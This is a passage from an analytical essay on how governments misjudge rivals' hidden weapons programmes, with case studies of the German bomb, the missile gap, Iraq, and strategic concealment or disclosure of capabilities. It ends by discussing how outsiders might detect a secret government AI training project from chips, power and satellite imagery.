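A government also cannot count on having a defector when it needs one. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff, yet the treaty had been in force for fourteen and a half years before Pasechnik left. Most employees did not officially know what they were hiding, and the KGB closely watched the few who did. The number of people who know the purpose of the work and are able to get out is therefore a better guide to the chance of a leak than the total number of staff. This also affects how far anyone should rely on whistleblowers at secret AI sites.

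## When the hidden programme was smaller than feared

Governments also overestimate what a rival is hiding. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would build hundreds of missiles sooner than it did. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that no longer existed.

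### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. According to HistoryNet, they were also known to have started uranium research two years before the Americans, and they quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard urged President Roosevelt to act in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The programme cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

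Germany made the opposite choice in June 1942, as Belfield and Ruhl recount in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). Albert Speer, the armaments chief, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years. Their estimate was good, since the Americans took three years and nine months from Roosevelt's approval to their first test. The Germans chose as they did because they expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war and needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

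German research continued after 1942, but according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* it never grew into a large industrial project. Historians have disagreed about the researchers' aims. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, contends that it was a real weapons programme and that the scientists knew what they were doing. If he is right, the Allies were correct that a weapons programme existed but overestimated its scale.

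The Allies learned this through a mission code-named Alsos, which General Groves set up to follow the advancing armies through Europe. It captured most of the leading German atomic scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of research documents, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). The mission found the most important papers in November 1944 at the university in Strasbourg, where the captured scientists refused to talk. That month, eight months before the first American test, the mission's scientific head Samuel Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon.

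Groves overestimated the German programme, which he feared was close to a bomb, and later underestimated the Soviet one, which he expected to take ten years. Hard evidence about both programmes was scarce, while German physics had a high reputation and Soviet industry a low one.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. It took hold after the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik in 1957. The main forecasts, with what American intelligence later believed, were:

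| Forecast issued | For | Soviet ICBMs or launchers forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 possible | About 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | About 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200, 400 or 700, depending on the agency | 105–120 (October 1963) |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | About 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | About 4 |
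| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 105–120 (October 1963) |

The figure of four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones, comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND and later wrote a memoir. He attributes it to the June 1961 estimate, and *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) follows him. That cannot be right, because a memorandum from that summer, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, gives the June figure as 50 to 100 and calls it probably too high. But four is plausible as a later count, since the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) concedes that even 10 to 25 was somewhat high.

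American intelligence understood the missile fairly well, because it could monitor test flights and photograph the test range. It knew very little about how many missiles the Soviets were making. Sherman Kent, the CIA's chief estimator, wrote in a draft briefing of February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He gave them because the threat was so serious that he felt he had no choice.

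The estimators filled gaps in the evidence by reasoning about what the Soviets ought to want. In August 1960 they issued *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which the Office of the Historian has since published. In it they admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch sites outside the test range, or any troops training to use ICBMs. They relied instead on Soviet strategic ideas, Soviet production habits and their own sense of the programme's pace. They also calculated how many missiles an attack on American bomber bases would take, but thought the answer too uncertain to indicate Soviet goals.

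Mirror-imaging made overestimates worse. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) says that predictions of Soviet output rising to 500 missiles a year were extrapolated from American industry.

The Soviets could probably have built many more missiles than they did. American intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome to field in quantity, and to wait for a better model. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the estimators had treated what the Soviets could build as a guide to what they would build. The Pentagon gave Congress estimates of the possible Soviet force until January 1960, when it switched to the probable force. The new forecasts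 were lower but still far too high.

The Army's intelligence chief had objected in the August 1960 estimate that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The prevailing view was that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not show that there were none. That was reasonable when the United States could see very little of the Soviet Union, but it became less so as the United States photographed more areas and found no sites there.

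Satellite photographs settled most of the argument. The first successful CORONA spy satellite flew in August 1960 and narrowed the uncertainty, though Day says in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only in late 1961. By September 1961, analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reduced the estimated Soviet ICBM force to 10 to 25 launchers. It also confirmed the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Air Force intelligence dissented, maintaining that there were about 50 ICBM launchers.

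### Who gains from a high estimate

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, often because someone benefits. The Air Force would operate most of the missiles and bombers the United States bought in response, and its forecasts were consistently the highest. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) compares the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961: 200 ICBMs on launchers from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA and 50 from the Army and Navy. Senator John F. Kennedy used the higher figures in his presidential campaign. Thielmann says it is hard to reach firm conclusions about anyone's motives. His caution is sensible because the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and had their own reasons to prefer a low number.

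The rival may also gain from being overestimated. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

Belfield writes that during the earlier "bomber gap" scare of the mid-1950s, American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, but the Soviets had 30 of the main type in 1956 and built only 93 in total. In the 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy the American ones in their silos. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) says the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missile force and that the window never existed.

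The effects of the missile gap scare are harder to establish. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or sped up immediately after the Soviet successes of 1957. Belfield thinks the scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years. That estimate looks too high, because his own timeline includes a failed American missile test in June 1957, before the scare began. The scare probably affected how many missiles the United States bought more than when it first had them.

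### Iraq: a miss and then a false alarm

American intelligence both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes within twelve years. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Analysts had not detected Iraq's formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, defectors and UN inspectors revealed that Iraq had been working on many different ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. The inspectors then dismantled the programme.

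The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official American inquiry into the later failure, calls this a "humbling discovery" that influenced estimates throughout the 1990s and afterwards. At first the influence was mild. Analysts thought that Saddam Hussein wanted to restart the nuclear programme but had not yet done so. In October 1997 they judged that he would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. Six years had passed since the war, and they could not say whether that period had begun, so by their estimate Iraq might already have had the material or might have been at least five years away.

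The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 was much more definite. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The estimate also said that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and probably up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It also found no biological stockpiles, mobile weapons plants or substantial chemical stocks. The agencies had been right about little except that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the UN's range limit.

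The main nuclear evidence was a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The Survey Group concluded that they were best explained as rocket parts. Nearly all the information on the mobile germ plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

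The Commission attributes these errors partly to the earlier miss. Iraq had hidden a large programme before, so it was reasonable to suspect that it was hiding one again. Over time the suspicion became a presumption, and analysts began in effect to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. They took contrary evidence as a further sign of concealment, so almost nothing could have changed their minds.

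The miss of 1990 cannot fully explain the later estimates, because estimates of the nuclear programme stayed cautious for years after it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, also separates the period before 2002 from the months between then and the war. By 2002 the inspectors had been gone for almost four years, and the Commission says the agencies had collected very little. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the estimates, but it relied partly on the analysts' own assurances, and people do not always notice or admit to such pressure.

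Some people drew better conclusions from the same information. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme because it thought the evidence inadequate. UN inspectors reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or a revived nuclear programme, as the Arms Control Association notes. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the nuclear threat in particular was largely knowable, because nuclear plants are large, expensive and dependent on imports. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt the nuclear work and destroy the weapons, so the agencies probably could not have been certain, but they could have reported how little they knew.

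### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

Every intelligence service that looks for hidden programmes has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. A service that demands more evidence will accuse rivals of fewer programmes that do not exist, but it will also miss more real ones. It can reduce both errors only with better evidence or better analysis.

A made-up example shows how steep the trade-off between missed programmes and false alarms can be. Suppose a service is watching 100 suspicious projects, of which 20 are secret weapons programmes and 80 are innocent. It scores each project on how suspicious it looks. The innocent projects' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weapons programmes' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread but an average of 1.5, so the two groups overlap. The service raises the alarm about every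 project that scores above a set threshold.

| Evidence and threshold | Weapons programmes caught (of 20) | Innocent projects accused (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, threshold 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Same evidence, threshold 0.22 | 18 | 33 |
| Better evidence (average 3), threshold 1.72 | 18 | 3 |

If the service lowers its threshold for raising an alarm, it catches eight more weapons programmes, for a total of 18, but makes 28 more false accusations. Almost two-thirds of its alarms are then false. With better evidence, it catches the same 18 programmes and makes only three false accusations.

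The forecasts of 1960 closely resemble the first two rows. According to the CIA's history, the agencies shared all their evidence, yet the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was four times the Army and Navy's. The agencies disagreed about what to assume where they had no evidence. The satellites then moved American intelligence towards the third row.

If a miss does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, an alarm is worth raising when the probability of a real programme is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). A government that thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on any probability above 10 per cent. After a painful miss, officials tend to raise their estimate of *M*, so some extra false alarms are reasonable. The error over Iraq was worse because analysts treated contrary evidence as concealment, which lowered the threshold and also threw away information that could have distinguished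 innocent projects from banned ones.

### What a list of famous surprises leaves out

Counting the well-known cases cannot show whether overestimating or underestimating a rival's hidden programme is more common, because cases become famous for being mistakes. Accurate forecasts get less attention. The September 1961 estimate, for example, forecast 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers for mid-1963, and a later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

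Lists of surprises also leave out hidden programmes that failed before they could surprise anyone, such as Japan's atomic project, and programmes that nobody has ever found. False alarms are also undercounted, because identifying one requires proof that the feared thing was absent. That proof came from invading armies in Germany and Iraq, and from satellites in the case of the Soviet Union. Without it, people can go on believing in a programme that never existed.

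Belfield wrote his essay to warn AI researchers against assuming that they are in a race, and his two main cases are the German bomb and the missile gap. A reader objected that he had mentioned the underestimated Soviet bomb only briefly and that it had not affected his conclusions. Belfield agreed that the essay did not define the full set of cases and might have selected them by their outcome. He said he had meant it as a cautionary tale and was not claiming that overestimating a rival is the most common kind of mistake. The essay works as a cautionary tale, but it can't be used to estimate how often rivals are overestimated.

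A fair sample would have to start from the estimates instead of the outcomes. A researcher could take every estimate an intelligence service made about certain kinds of foreign programme over a fixed period and compare each with what archives later showed. The estimates would need dates and probabilities clear enough to score. The sample should cover several services and rivals, and it should keep unresolved cases, marked as unresolved.

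The CIA has done part of this in two reviews that are now declassified, a 1976 evaluation of strategic estimates from 1966 to 1975 and a 1989 review of its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces. Reviews like these are better evidence about error rates than any collection of famous cases. But these two cover only US estimates of the Soviet Union, mostly about weapons the US already knew existed, and the CIA was evaluating its own work.

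### Which mistake costs more

Writing on AI policy also discusses false alarms about rivals. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might safely run a single project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. She writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. Her example of a risk they accepted is the small chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. A government that wrongly believed a rival was close behind might accept similar risks with AI.

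The claim holds for Germany but not for the Soviet Union. The article she cites, by Belfield and Ruhl, attributes the bomb project to fear of Germany and the later missile build-up to fear of the Soviets. American officials *underestimated* Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, and the ten-year lead they expected gave them no reason to hurry.

Hastings-Woodhouse also says that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI. Her main example is the panic over DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Later analysis suggested that simple extrapolation could have predicted the model's performance. But Langan Riekhof and Lin use R1 as an example of underestimation, because it overturned an assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Both accounts can be true, since different people may have made different mistakes, and someone who had written off Chinese developers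 in December could easily have overrated them by February. One release is therefore weak evidence of which way Western observers usually err. In 2022, well before R1, Belfield and Ruhl had dismissed talk of an "AI gap" by pointing to the American lead in chips, research and talent.

She proposes keeping the people who track foreign AI strictly separate from the people building it, so that the builders cannot exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. The Air Force's forecasts support this, but the CIA, which did not operate missiles, still forecast 150 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961. Separation removes a motive to exaggerate, but analysts can still overestimate a rival's programme when they lack evidence.

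Others think underestimates are the worse mistake. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that once a new technology is out in the world, it may be too late to shape its use or prepare for its effects. A reader of Belfield's essay argued that the scientists in 1942 were correct to give heavy weight to the possibility that Hitler would get the first atomic bomb, even if it was unlikely. Belfield largely agreed, and he and Ruhl write in their article that the scientists were "surely right" given what they knew.

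That argument is persuasive for the German bomb, where missing a real programme could have lost the war, but it does not show that false alarms generally do little harm. The alarm over Iraq helped to start a war. The alarm over Germany mainly led the US government to build a bomb of its own, and the government did not stop or slow that work when better evidence arrived, though it could have. After the Allies learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project for that reason, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told his colleagues why. Belfield notes that the United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either.

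## Why states hide some capabilities and show others

Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have. Later Soviet leaders denied having germ weapons that they did have, so those weapons deterred nobody. A state's choices about what to show and what to hide partly determine how outsiders see it. The choice is hardest for a clandestine capability, meaning a military capability that loses much of its value once a rival knows about it.

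Most weapons work best as a surprise but still work once the enemy knows about them. An enemy who has read about a new tank still has to stop it. But a clandestine capability usually depends on a particular weakness that the enemy can repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of alleged American methods for disabling North Korean missiles before launch with cyber and electronic attacks. If North Korean engineers found the flaws, they could fix them, and the methods might stop working entirely. Codebreaking is similar because the enemy can change its ciphers, as Germany could have done if it had learned that Britain was reading Enigma.

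### The Doomsday Machine problem

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. Moscow has not told anyone, so the machine does not deter a rogue American general from ordering an attack. Mahnken (2020) writes in *Selective Disclosure* that the Soviet Union fielded a real version, called Perimetr, and did not disclose it for some time.

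Green and Long point out that the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* would have worked just as well if everyone had known about it, so its owners had no reason to hide it. A state whose capability depends on secrecy faces a dilemma. If it keeps the capability hidden, it wins no concessions. If it describes the capability without proof, the rival may not believe it, like the American general in the film who suspects a "commie trick". A demonstration would be more convincing, but it would also help the rival's engineers design a countermeasure.

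Hiding a weapon to help win a war can also make war more likely, because a rival that doesn't know about the weapon may overrate its chances and attack. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Lewis (1989) warned that the better the United States hid its key weapons, the more the Soviet Union might overrate its own chances.

### When showing pays

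Most scholars used to think states had few incentives to signal clandestine capabilities. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, for example, thought a new technology's value lay in its wartime impact, so states had little reason to reveal it beforehand. If that were always true, deterrence would be weaker, because each side would be too optimistic about a war for reasons it could not share.

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal*, an article in *International Security*, that the older view is too sweeping, though they accept it for some situations. In a major war, a state will simply use what it has. In a crisis, showing a secret weapon might make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix its weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), the journal's podcast about the article, Long says that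 showing capabilities is most useful in a long peacetime competition, when a state has time to turn the rival's caution into lasting political gains or to influence which forces the rival builds.

Even in peacetime, whether a state hides or shows a capability depends on the capability's **uniqueness** and the rival's **responsiveness**. Uniqueness here means whether the state has another way to do the same job. The article's summary describes it as whether the capability can be duplicated, which readers could easily take to mean duplicated by the rival. Responsiveness is how quickly and effectively the rival could counter the capability.

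| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| **State's only way to do the job** | Hide | Depends on the case |
| **One of several ways** | Depends on the case | Show |

Green and Long's example for the top left is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s known from East German intelligence sources. It was supposed to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it would have exploited fairly easily, so the United States said nothing about it.

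For the bottom right, they suggest the American response after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about how it happened. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were slow to change and powerful enough to resist an overhaul.

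### The evidence from submarines

The article's two examples were chosen to fit its table, so they are weak evidence. Its main evidence is a longer case study of how the United States hunted Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking these submarines. American officials thought the tracking gave them a warning of major war that they could not easily get elsewhere, and they expected the Soviets to fix the problem quickly if they discovered it. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the Navy guarded the secret closely.

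The United States tried to hide its ability to track Soviet submarines, but John Walker, who ran a spy ring inside the US Navy, revealed it to Moscow. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range, which let their submarines stay near home under the protection of ships and aircraft. The United States took years to recover some of its ability to track them.

By the 1980s American officials were confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if its engineers knew exactly what was wrong. Admirals began testifying to Congress about their success. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial strength and convince them it was too high to climb.

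The theory predicts the change from secrecy to openness, and *Conceal or Reveal* treats that change as confirmation. The change is better evidence for responsiveness than for uniqueness, since Long explains the new openness by how difficult the repair was for the Soviets. Walker's spying complicates the explanation, because by the 1980s Moscow already knew some of what the admirals were revealing. But the Navy did not discover the spying until 1985, so it cannot explain any openness before then.

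American confidence about Soviet submarines rested on an estimate of Soviet capability that was not especially good, since the United States missed the foreign technology that made the later submarines quiet. A state that shows a weapon because it thinks its rival is too backward to respond can underestimate that rival, as American officers underestimated Japanese torpedoes.

### A worked example

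A state can sensibly hide one capability and show another. Suppose it puts the chance of war with its rival over the next ten years at 20 per cent. It has two secret capabilities, each worth 100 points in a war. Showing either one now would bring 6 points of political gain, including any reduction in the danger of war.

Capability A exploits a software flaw. If the state shows it, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival will repair the flaw. The state would then lose 90 of the 100 points, because it has no substitute. Capability B tracks submarines. If the state shows it, there is only a 20 per cent chance that the rival will counter it. The state would then lose 30 points, because other sensors can do most of the same tracking.

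| | Capability A | Capability B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wartime value if hidden | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Expected wartime loss from showing it | 0.2 × 0.9 × 90 = 16.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 = 1.2 |
| Political gain from showing it | 6 | 6 |
| Total if shown | 20 − 16.2 + 6 = 9.8 | 20 − 1.2 + 6 = 24.8 |
| Better choice | Hide | Show |

The state should show a capability when the political gain is larger than the expected loss, which is the chance of war times the chance of a countermeasure times the value the state would lose. The decision is closer in mixed cases, such as a replaceable capability that the rival could easily counter. If the chance of war is 20 per cent, the chance of a countermeasure is 90 per cent and the value at stake is 30 points, the expected loss is 5.4 points. This is slightly less than the political gain of 6, so the state should show the capability. If the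 chance of war rises to 25 per cent, the expected loss becomes 6.75 and the state should hide it. This assumes that the political gain stays at 6, although a frightened rival might concede more.

### What the critics add

A state can show what it is able to do while hiding how it does it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that Green and Long use "capability" for pieces of equipment when it should mean the ability to do something. A navy could let its rival know that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding how the missile finds them. This approach works well for missiles but less well for software flaws, because a rival that learns someone can switch off its radars will start looking for the flaw.

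Holmes also thinks secrecy has military drawbacks that Green and Long leave out. Crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s in such secrecy that its army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun had minimal effect in the Franco-Prussian War.

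Another danger is that the rival will copy what it sees. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange of letters between Green and Long and two critics, discusses this risk of technological diffusion. A countermeasure only takes an advantage away, whereas a copy gives the rival a new weapon, which it may also pass on to others. Even a vague disclosure can help the rival's engineers decide to try something by showing them that it works, as Hiroshima did for Soviet physicists.

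The risk of copying can reverse the result for capability B. Before counting that risk, showing B leaves the state 4.8 points better off. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will copy B, and a copy would do 50 points of harm, the expected harm is 5 points. That is more than the gain, so the state should hide B. A capability can be hard to counter but easy to copy, so a state has to judge the two risks separately.

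### Stealth aircraft and a rigged missile test

Mahnken uses the term selective disclosure for revealing a capability in order to provoke a response, such as making a rival spend money on defences. His cases show that other factors, including domestic politics and budgets, also influence these decisions. The United States developed the F-117, the first operational aircraft designed to be nearly invisible to radar, in great secrecy. But the magazine *Aviation Week* reported on the early research in June 1975, and in August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, shocked the programme's managers by announcing that the country was developing stealth technology. Brown wanted to deflect election-year criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 would also soon need a budget too large to hide.

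Brown did not say that the Air Force was building operational aircraft. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, and the Pentagon unveiled it on 10 November 1988, two days after a presidential election. The Reagan administration had accused its predecessor of using stealth to win votes and did not want to do the same. It showed the larger B-2 bomber twelve days later. Secrecy had been the B-2 programme's top priority, ahead of performance, and may have added 10 to 15 per cent to its cost.

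Green and Long's theory fits stealth fairly well. American intelligence had a good source inside a Soviet radar design bureau and judged in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade. The United States could therefore disclose a good deal at little risk. But the theory's two conditions do not explain why it made the disclosures just after an election. An analyst who treated every disclosure as a strategic signal would have missed much of what was happening in Washington.

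According to Green and Long, the United States also allegedly tried to escape the dilemma by feeding Soviet intelligence misleading details, so that Moscow would believe in stealth without learning how to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. That is consistent with a successful deception, but the Soviets might have had no such system even without it.

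The effect on Soviet spending is also uncertain. Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet air defence budget rose by 8 per cent a year. The increase began while the plane was still officially secret, so the unveiling cannot have started it. Brown's announcement and the press reports may have contributed.

The Homing Overlay Experiment was closer to a bluff. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a missile's re-entry vehicle with an interceptor. The program's directors had planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit to Soviet observers. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosive but illuminated the target to make it easier to find. The interceptor hit it.

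Mahnken suggests that American missile defence work had a marked effect on Soviet leaders, and quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, in support. But Dobrynin was describing Moscow's reaction to a statement by President Reagan, which is weak evidence that the test fooled anyone. The Pentagon gave up the deception programme partly because exposure would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technology that the programme was meant to strengthen.

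### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Some analysts are more optimistic about crises than Green and Long. Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses a formal model of two rival states to identify three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense:

- **To substitute for force.** A much stronger state whose rival underrates it can show a new weapon instead of sending ships or bombers.
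- **To reduce risk.** When the two sides are about equal and one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders fear losing power, the other can use a new weapon to remind it of the danger.
- **To compensate for weakness.** A state that has fought badly elsewhere can show a new weapon to repair its reputation. Jensen expects Russia to do more of this than the United States because of its losses in Ukraine.

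These conditions are very broad. A state may reveal a weapon when it is much stronger than its rival or when the two are about equal, so knowing the military balance does little to predict whether it will. When they are about equal, the decision depends on how rival leaders feel about risk, which intelligence services find hard to judge. Jensen also warns that early disclosure gives a rival time to copy or counter the weapon.

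Lewis had looked at the same question 35 years earlier, after an Air Force general asked RAND about it, and concluded that revealing a weapon in a crisis would seldom be worthwhile. A new device mainly impresses technical experts, and the message may get weaker or garbled on its way up to the leaders who decide on war. Those leaders usually have political reasons for the confrontation, which a new weapon does not remove. If they back down, the rivalry continues and their engineers start working on a countermeasure.

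Lewis is more convincing, at least about fragile capabilities. In the CSIS model, the rival notices the weapon and revises its view of the military balance. Lewis's first objection is that this may not happen in time. The American experts who rejected the report on Japan's Type 93 torpedo had much longer to consider it than they would have had in a crisis. Lewis saw more promise in occasional peacetime disclosures. A rival that has been surprised a few times may start to worry about what else it has missed.

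### What a rival has on show

Anyone measuring a rival's strength sees a selected sample. In the worked example, an observer who counts only what the state shows will credit it with 100 points and miss the other 100. A weaker state that owned only capability B and a convincing fake would appear to have 200, so the observer would wrongly rank it above the first state.

Fake weapons are attractive to show because they have no wartime value to lose if a rival develops a countermeasure. The main risk is exposure. In 1955, when Americans were already worried about a bomber gap, the Soviet air force arranged a flyover of its few M-4 Bison bombers to make it look as if it had many more. Mahnken recommends that the United States sometimes hint at weapons that may not exist. If governments follow his advice, outsiders will have even more reason to doubt what they see.

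Appearances can also mislead even when no one lies. The strategist Edward Luttwak, whom Holmes cites, noted that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennas in full view on deck. American ships looked weaker because they kept their missiles inside the hull, although Luttwak thought their technology was far better. Holmes sees the same problem with China's newer destroyers, which resemble American ones but may not fight as well.

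Examples of hidden strength are harder to find, because the best ones may still be secret. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that analysts long underrated how well the United States could track missile submarines and mobile missiles, because they considered both very hard to find. Many of these analysts wrote in the West and had far better access to American sources than Soviet scholars did.

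Whether outsiders underestimate or overestimate a rival therefore probably depends on the kind of capability. They will tend to underestimate it in codebreaking, cyber attack and electronic warfare, where one fix by the target can ruin years of work. They are more likely to overestimate it when the rival shows off something impressive that nobody outside can test. Estimates of large, sturdy weapons that are hard to counter should be the least distorted, since the owner gains little by hiding them.

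To judge whether it is ahead of its rivals, a state needs to know its own secret capabilities as well as theirs. Green and Long write that very few people in the American government routinely see a full picture of both American and foreign clandestine capabilities. Participants in classified war games may have to trust in secret weapons, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", without knowing what they do.

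The theory predicts that a state will hide a tool that rivals could quickly copy and counter, and Long says that such a capability will stay among the most closely kept secrets if it is also unique. If such a tool has not been seen in public, that is therefore very weak evidence that a rival does not have it. The prediction is less firm if the tool will soon be obsolete or its owner already has a replacement, because Mahnken thinks a state may then gain by showing it. The prediction also fits governments better than companies, which have products to sell. War on the Rocks has published a complaint that newer defence firms, with habits from Silicon Valley, disclose too much, and AI developers also have commercial motives to disclose.

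## Secret government AI projects and the limits of detection

To train a frontier AI model in secret, a government would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, people who know how to use them, and as much electricity as a small city. Outsiders would very probably notice a project as big as the largest commercial sites. The published evidence gives much less reason to think they would notice one a tenth of that size or smaller.

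Researchers compare sites in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used to train AI models. A site with newer, faster chips can have more H100-equivalents than chips.

### What a project needs and what outsiders can see

| Need | Trace it leaves | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and shipping records | Where the chips ended up |
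| Power | Substations, power lines, a heavy load that hardly varies through the day | What the power is for |
| Cooling | Rows of cooling towers or chillers | Which chips are inside |
| Buildings | Cleared land, large halls, backup generators | Who uses the site |
| Staff | Recruitment, job changes, people who may talk | How far the work has got, unless someone does talk |

Together, these traces can reveal a lot of detail. *Huawei Horinger*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, follows a Chinese data centre from October 2023, when workers began clearing land for it in Inner Mongolia. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts (MW) of power for the computers. Epoch AI dated each building's start partly from the coloured smears that spinning cooling fans leave in satellite pictures. For one building it also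 noted the cars parked outside. The pictures could not show the number of chips, so Epoch AI estimated it from company disclosures, the chips Huawei had available and the reported share of racks in use.

FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* has the same limit. It finds that images at 50-centimetre resolution are sharp enough to identify data halls, substations, generators and cooling towers. Images can also show when construction does not match a developer's announced timetable. But FAS looked mainly at sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit inside ordinary buildings. Epoch AI likewise says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites below 100 MW are too obscure for it to find, and that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it.

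That last gap may matter more than the missing buildings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government could therefore do secret work in a known data centre, as the Soviet Union did in Biopreparat's buildings.

### Counting the chips

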